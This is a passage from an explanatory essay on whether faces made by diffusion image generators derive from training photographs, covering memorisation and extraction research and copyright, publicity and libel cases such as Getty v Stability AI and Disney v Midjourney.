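Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute their networks' success to wave-like patterns that follow the outlines and smooth areas of a picture. The network keeps the parts of a noisy picture that fit these patterns and suppresses the rest. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) gives further evidence for this in convolutional networks, which process a picture through small overlapping windows. Transformers, another common design, don't appear to use these patterns, so the explanation may not apply to transformer-based generators.

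### The patch mosaic

Kamb and Ganguli offer the most detailed account of how a new picture comes about. They also studied convolutional networks, which correct each pixel using only a small area around it and treat a given patch in much the same way wherever it lies in the picture. They worked out the best denoiser that obeys these two restrictions. It is again a weighted average, but of small patches instead of whole pictures, and each part of the new picture has its own set of weights. One corner can therefore end up matching a patch from one training picture while the opposite corner matches a patch from another.

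Their simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one entirely black and the other entirely white. The ideal denoiser could produce only those two. A denoiser that works out each pixel from only the three-by-three square around it can produce any picture in which every pixel matches the majority colour of its square. These include pictures with stripes two pixels wide, though neither training picture contains a stripe. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with their size.

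To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results. One test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For one type of network, the median r² was 0.96, where 1 would mean the formula predicted every pixel exactly. For another type, a version of the theory in which patches keep their original position worked better, with a median of 0.90. This makes sense for faces, since eyes and mouths appear in similar places across the collection. The theory also predicted mistakes in pictures of clothes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, parts of the picture more than a few pixels apart develop independently, so nothing limits the trousers to two legs.

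The patch theory fits less closely for networks with attention, a component that connects distant parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, its median r² for these networks was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a theory in which the network copies whole pictures. Stable Diffusion uses attention and works on compressed pictures, so the patch theory explains at best part of how it generates pictures. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) gives a related account, in which diffusion models make new data by combining small features learned from examples into larger ones.

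If the patch theory is right, a face that matches no training photograph is a mosaic in which each pixel has the value of a pixel in some training photograph. This is close to the collage that some critics describe. Unlike Hume's missing shade of blue, the mosaic contains pieces of its sources.

By the last stages, though, the pieces are less than about five pixels across. In a picture 32 pixels wide, five pixels can cover an eye, but an eye made of so few pixels hardly identifies anyone. Many people's photographs could also supply nearly the same piece, such as a patch of cheek, so it carries almost no information about the person it came from.

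### Getting training photographs back out

Generators do sometimes reproduce whole training pictures. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to make them do so, using systems from 2022. The researchers began with Stable Diffusion's training set, which they put at 160 million pictures. That is far fewer than EFF's figure of five billion, but still far too many for the model to store.

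The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 pictures with the most near-duplicates in the training set, because earlier work had found that models memorise such pictures far more often. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Pictures that start from different noise normally differ, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably memorised a picture. They then compared these near-identical pictures with the training set, first by a numerical measure of distance and then by eye.

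"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports 109 near-copies of training images. Of these, 58 percent were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, and most of the rest showed products, logos or posters. One was a portrait of the author Anne Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced almost unchanged when prompted with her name.

The result is easy to overstate or understate. The 109 recovered pictures make up less than one in a million of the training set, which fits EFF's estimate. But the researchers tried only 350,000 captions, and recovered a picture for about one in 3,200 of them. They had also chosen the captions most likely to reproduce a training picture. Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, although the search method makes that figure hard to interpret.

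Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures. That rate isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's, since the researchers tried only the top 1,000. A test of unusual pictures gives a better comparison. The researchers recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set, but three of the 500 most unusual in Imagen's. Each of those three appeared only once in the set, so duplication isn't necessary for memorisation, though it greatly increases the risk.

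An experiment with smaller models confirmed this. Nasr and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, generated about a million pictures and found copies of 1,280 training pictures. They then removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 training pictures and trained again. The new model still reproduced 986, less than a quarter fewer. The researchers expected removing duplicates to help more with larger training sets. Webster (2023) nevertheless found in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* that newer systems still reproduced some training pictures largely intact, even after their developers had removed duplicates. These copies vary in places, so simply comparing whole pictures can miss them. Webster recovered training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, among others.

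Extraction on this scale takes a lot of inside knowledge. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that earlier methods relied on help such as known captions or a searchable training set. An ordinary user who received a near-copy of a stranger's photograph would usually have no way of knowing that it was one.

When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable Obama that wasn't close to any single training photograph. Their test didn't count this as memorisation, because the test compares photographs rather than people. A generated face can therefore pass such a test and still show a real person.

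The researchers also tried to tell, from the model's behaviour alone, whether a given picture had been in its training set. A model usually removes noise more accurately from pictures it has trained on. With CIFAR-10 models, a test based on this difference correctly identified 71 percent of the training pictures while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of the others. The same kind of model reproduced only about 2.5 percent of the collection. So a picture can leave a detectable trace in a model that never reproduces it, though in large generators the traces of most pictures are probably much fainter.

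### Two models, two sets of faces

If two generators learned from entirely different photographs but produced the same new face, that face could hardly depend on any one photograph. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this by training pairs of networks on sets of CelebA photographs that didn't overlap. The sets ranged from one photograph to 100,000, and both networks in a pair were given the same starting noise.

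When trained on up to 100 photographs each, the networks reproduced their training pictures, so their results were unrelated. With 1,000, each network produced a distorted version of one of its training photographs. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that did not resemble the photographs in either set. In one of the published examples, though, the two networks followed the same path until about halfway and then ended with different faces.

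The lesson depends on how the researchers divided the photographs. They say that the two sets don't overlap and that they removed near-duplicates first, but they don't mention keeping all of a person's photographs in one set. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of about 10,000 people, or roughly 20 each, and two sets of 100,000 use nearly all of them. If the split was random, the chance that all 20 photographs of a particular person ended up in the same set is about two in a million. Unless the researchers deliberately separated people, almost everyone was probably in both sets.

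Two networks could each learn a film star's face from different photographs, and both could then produce it from the same noise. The experiment shows that a generated face needn't depend on particular photographs, but it doesn't show that the face is independent of particular people. The researchers found the same kind of agreement with photographs of bedrooms, so two networks can agree without having celebrities in common, but a test on bedrooms can't show how much a generated face depends on real people.

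### Taking one person out

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measured how much a generated picture changes when one person's photographs are removed from the training data. Retraining a model once for every person in a collection would take a great deal of computation, so they built models out of many separate parts, each trained on a different portion of the pictures. To remove a person, they switched off every part that had trained on that person's photographs, then generated the picture again from the same noise. They repeated this for each person in turn and recorded the largest change.

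Dai and Gifford built 24 image generators, with training sets of between 256 and 162,770 pictures. In six of them, they removed all the photographs of one person at a time. In two others they removed all the works of one artist, and in the rest a single picture. In all three cases, the removals changed the generated pictures less as the training set grew. Dai and Gifford conclude that with enough training pictures, it is no longer feasible to attribute a generated person to any of the real people in the training set. The same goes for artists, which would make it hard to pay illustrators according to their influence on each picture.

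Dai and Gifford tested whether removing a person matters less in a larger training set simply because one person is a smaller fraction of it. Using handwritten digits, they divided the training set into 96 groups so that each removal took out the same proportion whatever the size of the set, and the changes still shrank as the set grew. They also retrained more than a thousand ordinary models from scratch on digits, to check that their unusual design wasn't responsible, and found the same trend. These checks are useful, though digits are much simpler than faces.

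This is the best available evidence about a face that matches no training photograph. When the training set is large, such a face would often have looked almost the same if any given woman had never been photographed, so it is derived from her only in a very weak sense. This may not hold for every face, because the experiments give averages and distributions, and some faces depend on one person more than others do. The largest training set in the experiments had only 162,770 pictures. Commercial generators train on far more, which should further reduce most people's influence, but some people appear in their training sets thousands of times.

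Removing people from the training set one at a time can also hide a dependence on several of them together. Suppose the set includes identical twins and the generator produces a face just like theirs. Even if that face depends on their photographs, removing either twin alone might change it very little, because photographs of the other would supply the same face. The same problem arises, to a lesser degree, with any group of people who look alike.

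*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) tries to trace generated pictures to their sources by comparing their patches with patches of the training pictures, without needing access to the model. If Kamb and Ganguli are right about mosaics, comparing patches is sensible. But a training picture can resemble a generated one without having influenced it. Dai and Gifford found that the most similar training picture becomes a less reliable guide as the training set grows, because the generated picture often still resembles that picture after they remove it from training. They didn't test this patch method, which may do better, but it faces the same difficulty.

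### Leaning towards the training set without copying it

Research from 2026 suggests that an image generator can do something between copying and inventing. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate sets of CelebA faces, each containing 1,024 greyscale photographs 32 pixels square, but followed the networks throughout training. Early on, networks trained on different sets produced increasingly similar faces from the same noise. Later, their faces became less alike, and some began to look like photographs in the network's own training set.

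This drift started while the networks were still getting better at removing noise from photographs they had never seen. Engineers commonly treat that improvement as a sign that a model is learning the general pattern, and stop training when it ends. By then, these networks were already biased towards their training faces. A standard test for copying would have missed the drift, since it flagged fewer than one picture in a thousand.

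Garnier-Brun and colleagues explain the drift by the order in which networks learn. The coarse structure of a face is much the same in any set of photographs, so networks trained on different sets learn the same structure. They need more examples to learn finer details. When a network has too few, it fills in the details from the examples it has. This still improves its performance on new photographs, because a biased idea of the details is better than none. A face that matches no training photograph may therefore take its general shape from the whole training set and its finer features from a few people in it.

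The bias depends heavily on the size of the training set. When Garnier-Brun and colleagues used artificial data whose true pattern they knew exactly, the bias was large with 5,000 examples and negligible with 70,000. That fits the agreement Kadkhodaie and colleagues found with 100,000 photographs. Garnier-Brun and colleagues didn't test large generators.

A very large training set may still contain few examples of what a user asks for. Kaiser and Kollmann note that when a request restricts the ideal denoiser to one kind of picture, it averages only the training pictures of that kind. Their toy model predicts that narrower categories will behave like smaller training sets. A request for a woman of about thirty at a window draws on an enormous number of photographs, while one for an elderly woman in the costume of a particular Alpine valley may draw on only a few dozen. The people in those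 few dozen photographs would have more reason to check the result for their own likeness.

Kaiser and Kollmann use "structural memorisation" to mean any systematic difference in how a model treats training pictures and unseen ones, whether or not it copies them. They found this in well-performing models on all the collections they tested. The models removed moderate amounts of noise more accurately from training pictures than from new ones, and the gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller training sets. They also examined half-finished pictures during generation and found that, as training went on, the model's predictions grew closer to the training set than to comparable unseen pictures, though their similarity to the unseen pictures didn't fall.

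This implies that a new face will tend to resemble people in the training set slightly more than people outside it. If an editor used the woman at the window to represent women in general, her face would tend to be slightly closer to those of the women whose photographs Stability AI used. But Kaiser and Kollmann measured similarity to the 20 nearest training pictures together, so their result is evidence of resemblance to a group of similar training pictures and can't show that a face derives from any one person in it.

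Researchers also dispute which pictures a model memorises first. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) found that models memorise typical examples first, even when the training set has no duplicates. The researchers worked mostly with artificial strings of symbols, in which they could control how common each part was, and report the same tendency in models trained on images. The first strings that models reproduced whole were made of common parts. Before that, the models partially memorised the strings and used common parts too often. The researchers connect this to the blandness of much generated work.

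Artificial strings are useful because researchers can calculate how many matches with the training set would occur by chance. Suppose the training set contains 20 percent of all the valid combinations of certain parts, and a model generates 1,000 valid combinations. If every valid combination were equally likely, about 200 of them would be in the training set. If 360 are, the excess is 160 out of a possible 800, so Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues would put the degree of partial memorisation at 0.2. Counting all 360 matches as copies would greatly overstate the memorisation.

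Their finding seems to conflict with the extraction of unusual pictures from Imagen. Nasr and colleagues also found that the training pictures easiest to detect in CIFAR-10 models were extremely unusual ones. These results may still be compatible, because detecting that a model trained on a picture is different from getting the model to reproduce it unprompted. A strange picture may affect a model in a detectable way yet almost never be generated, while a typical one resembles what the model produces anyway. This explains the detection results better than the Imagen result, because Imagen did reproduce three unusual pictures, though only when the researchers went looking for them.

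If typical faces behave like typical strings, a generator is more likely than one might expect to produce something close to the photograph of a person with an ordinary face. She would also find it harder to prove that the generator had copied her, because many people look roughly like her. A fair sample of new faces would include some close to hers by chance, though nobody has calculated how many.

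## When copyright law calls a picture derivative

Whether a generated picture infringes someone's copyright depends on what it shares with an earlier work. Even if researchers could trace every part of the picture back to the photographs that influenced it, they still wouldn't know whether it infringed. Sobel argues for this version of the finished-picture view by criticizing a popular metaphor, the image generator as a "collage machine".

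### The collage machine

Sobel thinks that computer scientists could not find out whether an image generator makes collages, and that the answer does not matter. Both sides of the debate assume the opposite. Critics on social media compared generators to collage, arguing that people use other artists' pictures as inspiration while generators use them as samples. The *Andersen* artists later made the same comparison, describing Stable Diffusion as "a 21st-century collage tool". Defenders answered that a model holds no pictures to cut up and paste.

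The collage metaphor is hard to judge, partly because nobody has said what separates a collage from other pictures. Guadamuz rejects the metaphor because generated pictures are only similar to the training pictures, not the same. But Sobel points out that someone who pastes magazine photographs onto a canvas and covers everything with a blue wash has still made a collage, although no piece of it looks the same as it did in the magazine. She could also have used enlarged or black-and-white photocopies. Photocopiers themselves don't always copy everything on the glass. Some save space by reusing one patch of an image wherever another looks similar, and a copier has printed wrong measurements on blueprints as a result.

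Someone can infringe copyright with a paintbrush as easily as with a photocopier. In Sobel's view, infringement depends on what the copyist took. A painter who copies a portrait by eye may infringe even though the painting contains no piece of the original. Even if Kamb and Ganguli are right that a simple network's new faces are mosaics, the pieces are too small to contain much that a photographer could claim.

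The law professor Matthew Sag prefers to compare generators to papier-mâché, in which scraps of newsprint may show through but the finished object isn't meaningfully similar to any article. Sobel objects that blank paper works just as well for papier-mâché, while a generator trained on blank pages would be useless. That is true, but a generator could need photographers' expression during training and still reproduce none of it in a given picture.

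A finished picture can't establish infringement by itself, because coincidence is a defence for pictures as it is for songs. If a developer could prove that the model never trained on a particular photograph and that no user supplied it, even a near-perfect match wouldn't infringe. A picture's history matters in this respect, but that doesn't undermine Sobel's argument, which concerns how copying is done and not whether it took place.

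### The statutory test

Section 101 of the US Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works". Its examples include translations, musical arrangements, film versions, art reproductions and abridgments, and it also covers any other form in which someone may recast, transform or adapt a work. A derivative work can be lawful, as an authorised translation is. But the Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to make copies and derivative works, so anyone else needs permission or an exception such as fair use.

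Congress didn't intend "based upon" to be read so literally that it covers almost any picture by anyone who has looked at other pictures. In its report on the 1976 Act, the House committee explained that an infringing derivative work must incorporate some portion of the original, and that a piece of music inspired by a novel normally wouldn't infringe. In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a playwright claimed that the film *E.T.* derived from her musical, and argued that a derivative work need not be substantially similar to its source. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected the argument.

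Substantial similarity has no numerical threshold. In the Ninth Circuit, a court first sets aside what nobody can own, such as ideas and facts, and compares the expression that remains. If that expression is similar enough, a jury decides whether an ordinary viewer would find the works substantially similar overall. In a portrait photograph, the expression includes the pose, angle, lighting and framing.

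Sobel argues that judges find this especially hard with pictures, because they have to analyze a picture's parts and also respond to it as a whole. Style is the hardest case. In 2022 a Reddit user trained Stable Diffusion further on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert. The adjusted model produced scenes composed quite differently from hers but with much the same overall look. Sobel argues that a combination of choices can be protectable expression even when no single choice is, though many people would say that the model copied only her style, which nobody owns. In 1987 a federal court in New York called style "one ingredient of 'expression'" when it ruled that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's famous *New Yorker* cover.

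Sobel describes what courts have done without recommending it. The description is persuasive, but it doesn't imply that most generated pictures infringe copyright. In Mengert's case, someone had deliberately steered a model towards one illustrator, whereas a request for a woman at a window draws on the habits of a great many photographers. If a generated portrait did reproduce one photographer's distinctive combination of pose and light, that photographer might have a claim, but the women in the photographs wouldn't.

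### Why a person is not a work

A derivative work is based on an earlier work, and a human face isn't a work under copyright law. Copyright protects original works of authorship that somebody has created and recorded in a lasting form. Nobody is the author of a face in that sense, although a tattoo artist may own the copyright in a design on it. A picture therefore can't be a derivative work of a person, however closely it resembles her and whoever or whatever made it.

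In *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), the Ninth Circuit held that "a person's name or likeness is not a work of authorship", even when it appears in a copyrighted photograph. Abercrombie had bought a photograph of surfers at a 1965 championship in Hawaii from the photographer. It printed the picture in its catalogue and sold shirts like the ones they wore, without asking the surfers. They sued under California law for the use of their names and likenesses, and the court rejected Abercrombie's argument that federal copyright law overrode their claims. The court did not need to define derivative works, but section 101 defines them as works based on preexisting works. Since a person's likeness is not a work, a picture is not derivative merely because it shows a real person.

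A photograph of a person is a work and can have derivatives, but *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018) shows how little of the person its copyright covers. In 1984 Jacobus Rentmeester photographed the basketball player Michael Jordan leaping towards a hoop in a pose borrowed from ballet. Nike later commissioned its own photograph of Jordan in a similar leap and based a famous logo on it. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Rentmeester had plausibly alleged that Nike copied from his picture in the everyday sense. It still upheld the dismissal of his case, because Nike's photograph had a different background and arrangement, and Jordan's limbs were in different positions. Rentmeester could own his particular rendering of the leap, but not the idea of the leap or Jordan himself.

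Under copyright law, no picture is a derivative work of a person. Even a passport photograph isn't a derivative work of the passport's holder. People who want to defend generators can therefore be misled by the fact that a generated picture isn't a derivative work of anyone in the training set, which isn't evidence of how generated faces relate to real ones.

### A painter, a photographer and a generator

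Suppose a painter in a café draws a woman at the next table. In ordinary language the drawing derives from her, since he looks at her as he works and tries to capture her features. Under copyright law it isn't derivative, because it isn't based on an earlier work. The drawing is his own original work and he owns the copyright, however close the likeness. If she wanted to object legally, she would need some right in her own face.

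A week later he finds a professional photographer's portrait of the same woman and paints a careful copy. The photographer may sue, because the painting copies an earlier work. The artist Jeff Koons did something similar with Art Rogers's photograph of a couple holding eight puppies. He bought it as a note card, tore off the copyright notice and had an Italian workshop carve it as a painted wooden sculpture. In *Rogers v. Koons* (1992), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that he had infringed Rogers's copyright. The couple were not parties to the case. Anyone could show a couple on a bench with eight puppies, but Koons had taken Rogers's rendering of them, including the arrangement and the expressions. Carving it in wood, painting the puppies blue and putting flowers in the couple's hair did not excuse the copying.

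But Koons won in 2006, when the same court ruled that he could use part of Andrea Blanch's fashion photograph in a painting. As Sobel notes, Koons made the series that included this painting by scanning pictures into a computer and superimposing them on landscapes, which is much closer to what people mean by a collage machine than hand carving is. The court considered the painting fair use even though he had copied part of the photograph. Still, the two rulings are hard to reconcile with the view that copyright law forbids mechanical copying but allows copying by hand.

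The painter could also have used the photograph only to check the shape of the woman's nose and then painted her from another angle in different light. He would have learned facts about her face and taken little or nothing from the photographer, much as Nike did with Jordan's leap.

Suppose a painter studies thousands of portraits over many years, including a particular photograph, and then paints a woman he has invented. The photograph is among the causes of the painting, but if its pose, lighting and framing don't reappear, the painting isn't a derivative of it. If they reappear because he unconsciously remembered them, he can be liable for infringement, as George Harrison was after a court found that he had unconsciously copied "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord".

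A generator can do close equivalents of all this:

- It can't sit in a café, but it can produce a recognisable Barack Obama that isn't close to any one training photograph. Many painters have also painted Obama without ever meeting him. The picture shows Obama, and no photographer has much of a claim to it.
- It can reproduce a memorised photograph, as Stable Diffusion did with the portrait of Anne Graham Lotz. Whoever owns the copyright in the portrait is then in Rogers's position. Lotz, as the sitter, is in the position of the couple with the puppies.
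- It can invent the woman at the window. If she shares no photographer's expression, she is no more a derivative work than the painter's invented woman is.

So the test treats the finished pictures alike, whoever made them, as the finished-picture view predicts. But a painter in a café can portray a face without using a photograph, while a model given only a text request always relies on earlier pictures, so photographers may still have a complaint about the training.

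### Whether the model is itself a copy

In November 2025, two European courts reached apparently opposite conclusions, within a week of each other, about whether a trained model is itself a copy of the works it trained on. If it is, distributing the model could infringe copyright whatever its pictures look like.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. It alleged that the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on 12 million photographs, videos and illustrations from its websites, of which 7.3 million were copyright works, according to CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Getty conceded at trial that the training hadn't happened in Britain. It also dropped its claim about infringing outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that could produce them, according to Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026).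 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore didn't have to decide whether the training was lawful or when a generated picture copies a photograph.

The remaining copyright claim was that Stability AI had brought an infringing copy, the model, into the country. According to *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025), Getty had to prove that Stability AI had imported the model or dealt in it, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that the company knew or had reason to believe this. Smith accepted that software can be an article. But she held that the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were only the product of learned patterns and "do not store an infringing copy".

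Getty did win a limited victory over its trade marks, because some generated pictures carried its watermarks. An expert's test with the prompt "Obama, news photo" produced one such picture. One would expect a model to learn the watermark, since it appears on a huge number of different photographs. The model can learn to draw it without memorising any of them, so a generated picture can reproduce Getty's mark without copying any of Getty's photographs.

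A week later, on 11 November, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat. The claimant was GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. As Carpmaels & Ransford explain, the court relied on scientific literature about memorisation and found that training data can become embedded in a model's weights and remain retrievable. It treated the memorised lyrics as reproductions under the EU's copyright directive, and upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction and damages.

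In the London case, Getty never alleged that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs, so Smith didn't have to weigh evidence that it did. In the Munich case, GEMA could point to lyrics that came out of the model. A court could agree with both rulings by holding that a model contains a copy of a work only when someone can get the work back out. Under that rule, Stable Diffusion would contain a copy of the Lotz portrait, but not of the great majority of photographs in its training set. The London case therefore doesn't support the general claim that weights store no copies, nor does the Munich case support the claim that models are full of them.

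### Getty's appeal

Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy, according to *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025). The argument rests on section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, under which an imported article is also an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". The provision stops people from pressing counterfeit DVDs abroad and then shipping them to Britain. Getty wants the court to consider how Stability AI made the model rather than what it contains. It argues that if the company had trained the model in Britain, it would have infringed copyright by copying the photographs.

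Carpmaels & Ransford think Smith probably misread the provision. They compare training to baking a cake, where the making includes mixing the ingredients as well as taking the sponge out of the oven. In this comparison, the photographs are ingredients, even if nobody can recover them from the finished cake. The firm also argues that the word "also" in the provision introduces an alternative definition that doesn't depend on the article containing a copy.

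The cake analogy is a stronger argument than the word "also". The preceding subsection already covers articles whose making infringed copyright, so "also" may only extend the same idea to imports. But the analogy has broad consequences. Suppose an illustrator in another country photocopies a book of portraits without permission, studies the photocopies and draws a face that resembles none of them. If the photocopying is part of making the drawing, the drawing becomes an infringing copy when a gallery brings it to London. Getty could reply that the illustrator's photocopying was only preparation, whereas copying pictures is part of training itself. The distinction is reasonable, but the Court of Appeal would have to find it in a provision written for physical goods.

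Getty's legal argument is similar to the training-source view but narrower. Under both, origin matters whether or not anything of the original survives. But Getty's argument is about the model, so even if Getty wins, it will not have shown that the picture of the woman at the window copies anybody's photograph.

The judge who gave Getty permission to appeal said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the appeal in 2026, when it was about to reach the Court of Appeal. OpenAI said it intended to appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Mills & Reeve. Neither ruling is necessarily final. Getty has also refiled its American case in California, where the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025) sets a jury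 trial for 18 January 2028.

### Disney and Universal v. Midjourney

An American case that Disney and Universal brought against Midjourney in June 2025 tests the finished-picture view more directly. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) notes that most earlier suits against AI developers concentrated on training. The studios complain about training too, but they mainly target the pictures Midjourney gives its subscribers. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) likens the service to "a virtual vending machine" and includes generated pictures of Darth Vader, the Minions and other characters. The studios allege that a subscriber can get such a picture with a simple request naming the character.

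American courts protect sufficiently distinctive characters as well as the films they appear in, so a picture of Darth Vader in a new pose can infringe copyright even if it matches no frame of *Star Wars*. A picture of Barack Obama in a new pose doesn't infringe a copyright in Obama, because a real person has no author and no such copyright exists. Studios can therefore bring a copyright complaint about a character's appearance, but the real people in the training set can't bring one about their own.

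Whether Midjourney or the subscriber is responsible for such a picture is a separate issue. The studios say that Midjourney infringes directly. If the court instead considers the subscribers the direct infringers, the studios argue that Midjourney is still liable for what they do, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on part of that alternative claim. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), it argued that a service isn't liable merely because some people use it to infringe, and that the studios hadn't alleged that Midjourney encouraged infringement. The studios, by then joined by Warner Bros., replied that Midjourney was misreading a March Supreme Court decision about internet providers, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports.

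The parties have also fought over how the studios obtained their examples. Midjourney wanted to see every prompt the studios' lawyers had tried, including those that produced nothing useful for the complaint. In June 2026 the court refused, treating the unused prompts as confidential legal preparation. It added that they were very few compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. In *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, Tushnet worries that the ruling makes it harder to find out how much effort it takes to get an infringing picture. That effort doesn't affect whether a picture of Vader is derivative, but it could affect how much harm the service does and perhaps who should be held responsible.

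The court hasn't yet decided whether Midjourney's pictures infringe or whether its training was fair use. In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and a sworn statement that it has left nothing out. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports that Midjourney's July motion was still pending in mid-October. The training data should help the studios prove that Midjourney copied their films, but they will still have to compare its pictures with their characters.

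The same federal court has let a similar case go ahead against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that in May a judge found it plausible that Hailuo's near-perfect likenesses of the studios' characters infringed copyright, both directly and through its users. The judge ruled only on the complaint, so the studios still have to prove infringement.

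## When an invented face counts as a real person's likeness

A woman who finds her own face in a generated picture may have a claim over her likeness, meaning a representation by which people can recognise her, but she can't sue as a copyright owner, because a person isn't a work. In many US states the right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, face or voice. If the picture leads people to believe something false and damaging about her, she may also be able to sue for libel. Either way, she has to show that people would take the figure to be her. Courts worked out most of the rules in cases about drawings, comics, novels and video games, long before image generators existed.

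### *Comedy III* and *Winter*

Gary Saderup sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawings of celebrities. One drawing showed the Three Stooges, a comedy trio who had died years earlier, and the company that owned their publicity rights sued him. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court had to reconcile those rights with the First Amendment, which protects drawings as well as words. It asked whether the celebrity's likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance of the work in question". Saderup lost because the court thought he had used his skill to make literal, conventional portraits. The court suggested that Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits might well pass the test, because Warhol used the faces to comment on celebrity itself.

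The same court applied the test to a comic book two years later. The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, brothers with albinism and long white hair, sued over a DC Comics series about the gunfighter Jonah Hex. Its villains included Johnny and Edgar Autumn, who had pale faces and long white hair but were half human and half worm. The names alone made the reference obvious, but in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003) the court ruled against the brothers because it found that the artists had used them as raw material for fanciful characters in a larger story.

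In California, being "raw materials" for a work weakens a person's claim, even though a supporter of the training-source view might use the same phrase for people in training photographs. The question comes up only if somebody is recognisable. Most women in a training set could find nothing in the picture of the woman at the window that identifies them, whereas the Winters could at least point to the hair and the names.

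A weakness of the test is that judges have to decide how much a work adds to a face. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit ruled on a college football video game by Electronic Arts. The game didn't name its players, but one quarterback had the same shirt number, height, weight, build and home state as Sam Keller, who had played for the same university. The majority held that the game was not transformative enough to defeat Keller's claim at that stage, since it showed him doing what he was known for. The dissenting judge would have considered the whole game, of which one quarterback is a very small part.

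### Generic figures and real lookalikes

The actress Lindsay Lohan sued the makers of *Grand Theft Auto V* over a character called Lacey Jonas, a celebrity hiding from photographers, and over artwork of a blonde woman in a bikini taking a selfie. A New York statute protects a person's name, portrait, picture or voice against use in advertising or trade. In *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (2018), the state's highest court accepted that a computer-generated figure could be a portrait. It still ruled against Lohan because Jonas was a generic depiction of a "twenty something" woman, without identifying physical characteristics.

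That reasoning applies easily to the woman at the window. Even if Lohan's photographs had helped a generator learn what young women look like, a figure that could be any of many women would not be a portrait of her. It would be different if the figure had Lohan's particular features, and a court would not need to know how the generator came to produce them.

A real person's face can also count as somebody else's likeness. The fashion company Christian Dior wanted Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis in an advertisement showing a fictional wedding. Knowing that she would not agree, the company's agents hired Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked remarkably like her. Onassis sued, and a New York judge stopped the advertisement in 1984. Reynolds was free to earn money from her own face, but Dior could not use it to make readers think Onassis was in the advertisement.

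The Onassis case counts against the idea that a picture's origin settles whom it shows. Reynolds sat for the photograph, but Onassis had the claim because readers would recognise her in it. The case also shows why resemblance alone isn't enough to give someone a claim. If it were, Reynolds would have needed Onassis's permission to appear in any advertisement. As Goodman observed, resemblance is symmetric, unlike depiction, so Reynolds resembled Onassis exactly as much as Onassis resembled her.

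### Fictional characters in libel law

Libel law has dealt with invented people for longer, mostly in written fiction. Paul Bindrim, a Californian psychologist, ran nude group therapy sessions. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell joined one after signing an agreement not to write about it, and then published *Touching*, in which a therapist called Simon Herford runs similar sessions and treats his patients crudely. Herford is a psychiatrist with long white hair and white sideburns, while Bindrim was clean-shaven and had short hair.

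In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeal court upheld a libel verdict against Mitchell and her publisher. The test was whether a reasonable reader would understand the character, Herford, to be the plaintiff, Bindrim, acting as described. Several witnesses had recognised Bindrim, and recordings of his sessions matched scenes in the book. The court also found that Mitchell knew her account was false, since she had attended the real sessions. A dissenting judge objected that Bindrim and Herford had little in common except a method of therapy.

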